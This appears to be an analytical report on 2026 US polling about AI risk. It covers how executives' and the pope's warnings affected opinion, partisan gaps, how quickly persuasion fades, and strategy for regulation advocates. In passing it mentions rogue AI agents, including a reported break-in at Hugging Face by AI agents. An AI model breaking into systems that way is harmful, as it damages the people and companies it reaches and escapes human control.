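The poll is compatible with a shift of up to about 10 points, which would be as large as the persuasion effect of some newspaper op-eds, but also with no effect.

The interviews ran from five to eight days after Amodei's essay. If the temporary part of the essay's effect had faded with the four-day half-life of a campaign ad, 42% of it would have been left when the interviews began and 25% when they ended. Continuing news coverage probably slowed the decline. The August poll is an imperfect baseline because it came after the employees' petition of late July and Altman's remark that month that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, so some people may already have become more worried.

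Quinnipiac's series shows no rise between March and September 2026, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, calls the result "little changed". The share expecting more harm had risen earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Part of that increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, 54% expected more harm in April 2025, 62% in March 2026 and 61% in September. So most of the rise in pessimism on this measure came before the encyclical, the Hugging Face incident and the slowdown calls.

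But a question about day-to-day life is a poor measure of the effect of a warning about swarms of rogue agents. Someone could become afraid for humanity after reading Amodei's essay and still expect a chatbot to be useful. The YouGov question about the end of humanity is closer to what he was warning about, and the only large change in its answers was among liberals, over more than three years.

A rise could also have causes other than Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident. Reuters reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI becomes an existential threat within a decade above 10%. The article also mentions worries about jobs, cybersecurity and data center noise. The midterm elections of 3 November were approaching, and data centers were an issue in several major races. In the last week of September Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who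 said AI must stay under human control.

### High numbers with nothing to compare them to

Most of the figures that made headlines measured how worried people were, not whether their views had changed. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September, found that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, read this as proof that the public was accepting the AI leaders' warnings. People who see a "moderate" chance are not necessarily terrified, though 17% did call it almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out. In May 2023, 61% had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity's future. The wording differed, but such a high figure three years earlier makes it hard to attribute the 2026 result to the September warnings.

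Politico's September poll came out four days after Amodei's essay, so some respondents probably answered before they could have heard of the essay.

Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 28-point gap between this and YouGov's 45% for the spring reflects different questions, not a surge in concern. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat from systems that do not exist yet. It takes much less worry to say yes to Quinnipiac's question.

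Quinnipiac also found that, after three weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in the Politico poll only 26% thought those leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. People may be readier to believe an executive they distrust when the advice seems to go against the company's interest, as a call to slow down its own product does. Neither poll tested this explanation.

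Poll questions about the pace of AI development were the closest to what the executives had requested. On 8 October, the Associated Press (2026) reported its poll with NORC, a research center, in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*. Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year, including Fox News, whose January result appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

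| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | about 2% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| Economist/YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | about 11% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

The October figure is in the middle of the earlier ones, which is weak evidence against a jump because differences in sampling and wording could hide a change of 5 points. The earlier figures do show that a large majority already held the executives' view before they stated it, so the calls for a slowdown had few people left to persuade on this point.

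The share of people who want a slowdown depends on the options a poll gives them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause its development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News similarly concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. To find out in 2027 whether support has lasted, pollsters will have to repeat one of these questions word for word.

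### Did the September mood last?

The polls of late October and November cannot settle this, mostly because they asked different questions. On 21 October Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Ipsos had also conducted the September poll for Reuters, but half of the respondents to that poll were unsure or did not answer, against about 1% in October. The answer options produced both an apparent rise in the negative share, from 39% to 57% in a month among all respondents, and an apparent fall, from 78% to 58% among those who took a side.

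*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It is a good guide to the overall balance of opinion and to the effect of offering a middle answer. Although it was published in mid-November, it provides little evidence about the weeks after the warnings, because its leading example, the 52% who are more concerned than excited, comes from the Pew Research Center's June survey.

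YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a rise in concern in interviews from 18 to 21 September. The Reuters/Ipsos series rose 3 points, but Quinnipiac's fell 2 points, so the size of any national rise is uncertain. The available polling dates are not enough to determine how much of it remained by December.

The Reuters/Ipsos question is the most promising one to repeat because it was asked just before and just after the essay, but polls of the usual size would be too small. If concern really rose by 3 points and half of that rise remained two months later, detecting the 1.5-point difference would take roughly 10,000 people per poll.

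Public opinion in December would also partly reflect newer warnings, because Leo's remarks came sixteen days after Amodei's essay and Amodei's second essay came in November. A fall in concern about AI would be just as hard to interpret. Campaigning on data centers ended with the election on 3 November, and if it worked as campaign ads usually do, its effect on opinion would have faded within days. Concern could then drop in November even if no one had forgotten the warnings.

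### A gap between the parties, and when it opened

In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is among the widest in any poll on AI risk that autumn. No earlier results by party exist for the same question, so the nearest comparisons come from other questions.

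| Poll | Question | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
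| YouGov, mid-September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats, about 75% | Republicans, about 50% | about 25 |

The questions and the groups change from row to row, and either can change the gap considerably, so the last column does not by itself show that the country divided within months. In the Politico poll, the gap varied by question even among the same people. Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause (58% and 44%) and 10 points more likely to see at least a moderate chance of destruction, but the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain.

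YouGov's series gives a true trend only for liberals and conservatives, and liberals account for nearly all of the widening. Their rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points even if both polls had only about 1,000 respondents, a quarter of them liberals.

The rise is harder to date. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that only 46% of Democrats were worried in February–March about a technology ending the human race, which suggests that a good part of the rise came after the winter. But liberals and Democrats are different groups, and questions about "a technology" seem to produce slightly less worry than questions about AI. The rise among liberals may therefore date from the spring, the summer of incidents or the week of the essay.

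Zaller's model would predict that voters split over AI risk according to which leaders they follow, since Trump's supporters heard him deny the danger while others heard the executives and the pope confirm it. Some of the evidence fits. Within a week of the "hoax" remark, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious. In October, only about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

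The timing fits less well. Republicans had already begun to diverge from Democrats on AI between 2023 and 2025, and the share of Republicans answering "too quickly" had fallen to 56% by late July 2026, weeks before the president dismissed the slowdown calls. The Politico poll came out two days after his remark, so it can hardly show the remark's effect.

The further drop among Republicans, to about half in October, is also smaller than it seems. If they were as likely as everyone else to have no opinion in July, about 63% of Republicans with an opinion said "too quickly", 8 points below the country as a whole. In October they were about 14 points below. The 6-point increase in the gap is within the margin of error of such comparisons, even before allowing for the change of pollster.

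Conservatives' concern about human extinction also did not fall, although a strong cue from the president should have lowered it. The warnings may never have moved conservatives, or they may have raised their concern before the president's reply lowered it again. The first explanation is simpler, because the second requires the two effects to roughly cancel out. The focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) also support the first explanation, since the executives' warnings had failed to convince conservatives there before Trump replied.

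Better evidence would come from comparing Republicans who followed the September news with Republicans who did not. If party leaders were sorting voters, the Republicans who followed the news should be less worried than those who did not, and the Democrats who followed it should be more worried. Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they had followed the news, so its data could be used for a first test. The comparison would still not prove the cause, since Republicans who follow AI news closely may have been less worried about AI to begin with.

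The leaders did not divide neatly by party either. Musk, who attended Trump's inauguration, wrote "Dario is right". The president's main opponents on this question were company executives and a pope, not Democratic politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, which suggests that most voters did not yet see it as one party's issue.

The same poll found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats and people who lean towards them make up about 47% of the public. Even if all of them disapproved, the other 20 points had to come from the remaining 53%, which means at least about 38% of that group disapproved. Many of those people were independents, but a good number were probably Republicans who had heard the president's view of AI and did not share it.

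## From concern to policy, and what follows for advocacy

Support for AI regulation was already strong among Americans before the warnings of 2026 and has grown slowly since, but the priority they give AI has risen quickly from a very low level. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less in an early October poll. Support for more regulation had risen only 6 points since December 2025, while the share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on had risen from 7% to 21%.

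### Broad support, with a catch in the wording

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure in the Annenberg panel was 68% in the summer, but the samples and questions differed, so the gap is not evidence of a rise. In the October survey, people who used AI every day were almost as likely to say this as those who never used it (73% and 76%), although regular users are far more optimistic about AI. Using a chatbot seems to ease people's worries without convincing them that the industry needs fewer rules.

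Support for regulation in general is a poor guide to support for any particular rule. In June 2026, two weeks after the papal encyclical, the advocacy group AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The policies included a temporary ban on any system more powerful than those that already existed. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
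|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| No regulation, or required guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| A ban, or required guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Either 63% or 21% of respondents in this poll preferred a ban, depending on the question, so a campaigner and an opponent could each truthfully report a figure that suited them. The same people answered all three questions, and most chose a moderate option when they had one. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but opposing something is easier than choosing a ban over the alternatives.

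AIPI's most impressive figure also needs care. Voters agreed by 84% to 7% that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, but the statement they rated included the claim that "there is a serious risk" and no opposing argument. When AIPI gave arguments on both sides of a formal safety review, support was 65%. Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, warns that interest groups often write biased questions and hold back results they dislike. Independent surveys also find majority support for regulation, but advocacy polls probably exaggerate its size.

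### How little priority AI has

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Among everyone else, about 5% (4 / 73) put AI in their top two.

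Voters who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue. The comparison is rough, because the 2% is a difference between rounded figures and could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and then opinion can move quickly. He compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which hurt Republicans more than earlier polls had indicated. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

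Polls from the autumn gave higher figures, mostly because they let people name more issues. In an AP-NORC poll on 8–12 October, 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the same poll, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, and twice as many wanted the cost of living to be one (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

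Polls on the midterm elections of 3 November gave both high and low estimates of how much AI issues mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI drove the votes of 1%, the lowest result for any option.

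| What people had to do | Date, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Say what drove their vote (Mills) | After 3 November | 1% |
| Name their top two issues (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | 6% |
| Name five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | Early October | 21% |
| Say which issues were among the most important for their vote (EconoTimes) | 8–12 October | 35% |
| Say whether data centers were a major factor (CBS News) | 3 November | Over half |

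Each row of the table is based on a different question, so the rows can't be read as a trend. But Navigator Research repeated its question, and the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in early October. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the 10-point rise since August has a margin of error of about 4 points.

That rise coincided with Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, the president's reply, and an election campaign in which candidates argued about data centers. The October reading came before the vote, so it cannot show whether AI kept its place after the campaign. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

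Voters changed policy where the question was on the ballot, even though AI was a low priority for them. In 41 local contests on data centers, the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped builders. People who would never choose a senator because of AI will still vote on a local measure when it is on their ballot, but they cannot vote directly on federal law. Campaigners for national rules have plenty of public support, but few voters treat the issue as a priority, and the campaigners disagree about how to change that.

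### Moving while people are still paying attention

One approach is to keep a bill drafted and sponsors ready, then introduce it in the days after a prominent warning, before the warning's effect fades. Navigator Research's series is the best evidence for this approach, because the priority people gave the issue rose much faster around the September warnings than support for regulation had risen all year. If the warnings contributed, they gave legislators a reason to act on something voters already wanted. Baum and colleagues' experiments also offer some support, since they tentatively suggest that specific opinions outlast general attitudes.

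Advocates may have very little time to act on a warning. If its effect fades as fast as a campaign ad's, with a half-life of four days, 9% of the fading part is left after two weeks. If it fades like the effect of news about casualties in Iraq, with a half-life of 30 days, 72% is left after two weeks and 30% after 52 days, the time between Amodei's essay and the election. Either way, Congress doesn't have time to pass a contested bill. Legislators can still hold a hearing, sponsor a bill or make a public promise within weeks, and those steps may keep them committed to the subject after voters lose interest.

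Campaigners cannot choose when the head of an AI company will publish an alarming essay, but they usually know the date of a vote. They may do better to run their message just before a vote than to introduce a proposal just after a warning. Campaign ads in 2000 had by far their greatest effect on votes just before the election. This approach suits a local ballot measure, whose date is known months ahead, better than a bill whose progress depends on a committee chair.

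Which policy advocates propose probably matters more than when they propose it. In AIPI's poll, 65% preferred a required safety review, while 22% preferred a voluntary one. A ban proposed right after a frightening essay would have to compete with a required review, and on AIPI's figures it would lose badly. Early enthusiasm can also mislead a campaign about what it can win. For example, support for a six-month pause may have slipped within days of YouGov's first poll after the 2023 letter.

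### One large event against a warning every month

A campaign that repeats its message steadily doesn't depend on the news. At best, each warning leaves a small lasting shift, the shifts add up, and each new messenger reaches people the others missed. A good messenger can also recruit other messengers. Three months after Pope Leo's encyclical came out, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers.

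The decay and accumulation formulas make it possible to compare this with a single dramatic event. Suppose that

- anyone who hears a warning moves by 5 points on the day;
- the large event reaches 60% of adults, a little under the 69% who said they had followed the slowdown calls in September 2026;
- each monthly warning reaches 15% of adults, which is about 40 million people;
- the fading part of every effect has a half-life of four days;
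- a pollster measures opinion one year after the start, a month after the twelfth monthly warning.

The large event initially moves national opinion by 0.60 × 5 = 3 points, and each monthly warning moves it by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points. After a month, only 2^(−30/4), or about 0.6%, of the fading part of each shift is left, so almost all that remains is the lasting part. If a is the share of the initial shift that lasts, the large event's lasting shift is 3a points. If every monthly warning adds its full effect, the campaign's 12 warnings produce a lasting shift of 12 × 0.75 × a = 9a points.

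That assumes a person's twelfth warning works as well as the first, and the climate panel gives reason to doubt it. Suppose instead that only the first warning a person hears leaves a lasting mark. If each month's audience is a fresh random draw, the share of adults who hear at least one of the twelve is

1 − 0.85^12 ≈ 86%.

If every warning reaches only people in the half of the country that follows the news, it reaches 30% of that half each time, and the share is

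0.5 × (1 − 0.70^12) ≈ 49%.

| Lasting shift after a year | 7% lasts | 22% lasts | 50% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large event | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Monthly warnings, each adds in full | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Monthly warnings, only the first counts, fresh audiences | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Monthly warnings, only the first counts, same half of the public | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |

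The values differ a great deal between columns, but the rows rank the same in each because the lasting share multiplies every row equally. The better strategy therefore depends on who hears the warnings, not on the lasting share, which is the most disputed number in the persuasion research. The monthly campaign beats the large event by a factor of three if every warning counts and by about 40% if the audiences are fresh, but loses if the same people hear it every time. Advocates gain more from finding a messenger whom a new audience listens to than from sending another letter to people who read the last one.

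Several of these assumptions could be wrong. Few campaigns can reach 40 million people every month, and a small warning may not move its audience as far as a sensational one. A longer half-life, however, would help the monthly campaign. With a half-life of 30 days, 22% lasting and every warning counting, recent warnings that had not yet worn off would add about 0.6 points to opinion at the time of the poll, while the large event's temporary effect would be long gone.

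If the decision comes ten days after the start, the large event is four times as useful, because the monthly campaign has issued only one small warning by then. Campaigners would also have trouble learning from experience which approach works, because most of the differences in the table are under 2 points and a pollster needs at least 8,000 people per poll to detect a change of that size.

When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry. A new federal agency came second with 33%, and AI companies and an international organization got 21% each. This result suggests that university scientists would make better messengers than executives for most audiences, although the question was about regulators rather than speakers.

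### Leading with jobs and power bills

The 2026 election gave advocates a strong reason to talk about everyday harms. CBS News found that most Republican and most Democratic voters opposed a data center in their own community. Mills reports that voters in focus groups described the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When Buchanan's team explained that data centers help run GPS and Netflix, some voters replied that those already worked fine.

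Among American workers, 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Jain found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits his view that people want action when a danger has arrived. It also fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children ranked above those about extinction.

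One objection is that anger about a data center may not carry over to rules for the models that run inside it. If one town refuses a data center, another can still accept it, and neither decision requires a company to test its systems. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the panel Mills covered that some parts of the country want the investment and that a national ban would be a mistake. He also said there was no robust set of policy answers on jobs yet. A campaign that wins an argument about layoffs but has no bill to propose wastes the public's attention.

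Campaigners also disagree about whether small laws lead to larger ones. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, understood the case for "starting with kids" but said time was short and argued for comprehensive federal oversight, including an agency that evaluates AI systems before release. A law on children's chatbots could build support for such an agency, or it could let legislators feel they had dealt with AI, and the 2026 polls don't show which is more likely.

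There is some evidence that talk of larger dangers helps the local cause. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, thought public warnings from AI executives had fed the anxieties people brought to the issue of data centers. Mamo heard something similar from voters, who were less angry about any one thing than about a world "spinning faster" and out of their control. If they are right, warnings and everyday grievances strengthen each other, and dropping either would weaken a campaign.

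It is also unclear whether the public finds catastrophe less worrying. When Navigator Research asked people for their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, compared with 35% each for the economy and for society. But the safety option combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and ordinary scams, so the 44% may mostly be people worried about scams.

Some rules would serve both causes. Persily said existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, and suggested pre-release testing and incident reporting as additional safeguards. A reporting law would cover both a chatbot that harms a child and a swarm of agents that breaks into a company's computers. Campaigners could defend it with whichever example their audience cares about.

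### Persuading legislators after the public has moved on

A law stays in force until someone repeals it, even after public concern fades. A campaign aimed at Congress or a state legislature needs to persuade only a few hundred people, whose staff follow the subject for years, so it could succeed even if the public forgot the original warning within a month.

Pope Leo's encyclical, the most useful case, urged lawmakers to create adequate regulatory tools. A month after it appeared, Flores (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* that it was entering discussions in Congress and state legislatures about children's online safety and labor rules. The Annenberg panel, surveyed during the same weeks, showed no detectable change in the public's general views on AI. Together, these findings are consistent with legislators responding to a warning that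 did not change public opinion.

The evidence for the legislative half of the claim is thin, though. It comes from Catholic policy experts, including an official of the US bishops' conference, who have reason to rate the pope's influence highly. Members of Congress may cite a popular pope in support of a bill they already favored. A fairer test would count references to the encyclical in hearings and bills, then check whether any legislators who had not supported AI rules before May began to support them.

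Politicians also respond to voters, sometimes faster than to moral argument. As Election Day approached, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more skeptical of data centers. Mamo read this as a reaction to public resistance, although he had not seen either man's private polling. If angry town meetings can change a governor's position, a campaign that ignores the public gives up its best way to influence policy.

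Companies lobby too, and their spending doesn't fall when news coverage does. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Because few voters prioritize AI, a legislator loses few votes by either supporting a safety law or quietly killing it. In an election with 300,000 voters, Buchanan's 1% would be 3,000 people, who could decide only a close race and only if most of them leaned the same way.

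### Staying out of the party fight

Neither party had a consistent lead on AI in polls from the autumn of 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small lead on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

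Under Zaller's model, a message backed by leaders of both parties can persuade supporters of both, which helps campaigners who want to keep AI a bipartisan issue. People also disagree much less about specific AI rules than about the general direction of the technology.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
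| Government does too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October) | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Prefer a required safety review to a voluntary one (AIPI, June) | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Support formal safety review (AIPI, June) | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Support protection for AI whistleblowers (AIPI, June) | 68% | 70% | −2 |

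People may use a general question, but not one about safety tests, to express a view of the president or the industry. The whistleblower question also named the bill's sponsors, a Republican and a Democratic senator, which made it easier for supporters of both parties to agree. But all the small party gaps were measured in June, and all the large ones after the president called the danger a hoax, so the gap on AIPI's questions may have grown since June. Repeating those questions now would show whether it has.

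Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on limiting environmental damage and competing with other countries. These results suggest that a campaign seeking support from both parties would focus on human control and jobs rather than water supplies or competition with China.

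Avoiding conflict may leave the issue with nobody to fight for it. Parties repeat their positions for years on issues that win them votes, and Democrats now have some reason to adopt this one. Most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic, and CBS News (2026) reported that Ohio voters who opposed new data centers backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race there. A Democratic campaign against AI companies would probably raise the issue's priority but lower Republican support for regulation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so campaigners for a federal law need Republican support. Campaigners in a state that one party controls might accept the trade-off.

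### Lost credibility and fatalism

Frequent warnings could make people stop listening, especially if the predicted disaster doesn't come. Polls show no clear sign of this so far. YouGov's measure of fear that AI will end humanity was about as high in spring 2026 as in April 2023, after many warnings and no catastrophe. The climate panel found no backlash against repeated messages either, but its participants never saw a prediction fail.

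Dated predictions carry the most risk. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and if nothing of the kind has happened by 2030, opponents will quote him. Campaigners probably gain little from giving a date, since in Menon and Zhang's experiment an earlier date for upheaval generally did not worry people more. A warning about what AI systems have already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, cannot be discredited by a deadline passing.

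Repeated warnings can also reduce trust in the person giving them without changing minds about the issue, as seems to have happened to Francis among conservative Catholics after *Laudato si'*. Scientists who join a campaign could lose some of the trust that made them useful, probably first among the people they most need to reach.

A warning can also work too well and make people fatalistic. Someone who is sure that AI will end badly and that nobody can prevent it has no reason to write to a senator. The 25% of voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction but did not rank AI among their top issues may include some people like this. A more ordinary explanation is that they could choose only two issues and picked prices and the war in Iran.

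Distrust is a better reason for the worry, because people can strongly want rules and still doubt that anyone will write good ones. In the survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report, 59% of Americans did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centers, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all. In Navigator Research's poll, 17% trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI.

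Two experiments give slight support for ending a warning with a step that readers think could work. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic speech increased demand for government action but not willingness to sign a petition. Fatalism would produce this result, but so would ordinary reluctance to sign things. In Johanna's experiment, average support for a federal regulator was highest after the hopeful article, but not significantly higher than after the frightening one.

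The voters who passed 27 local measures in November were evidently not fatalistic, at least about a building in their own town. To find out whether fatalism about AI risk is spreading, a pollster could ask people who expect a catastrophe whether government could still prevent it, and repeat the question in the same words every year.
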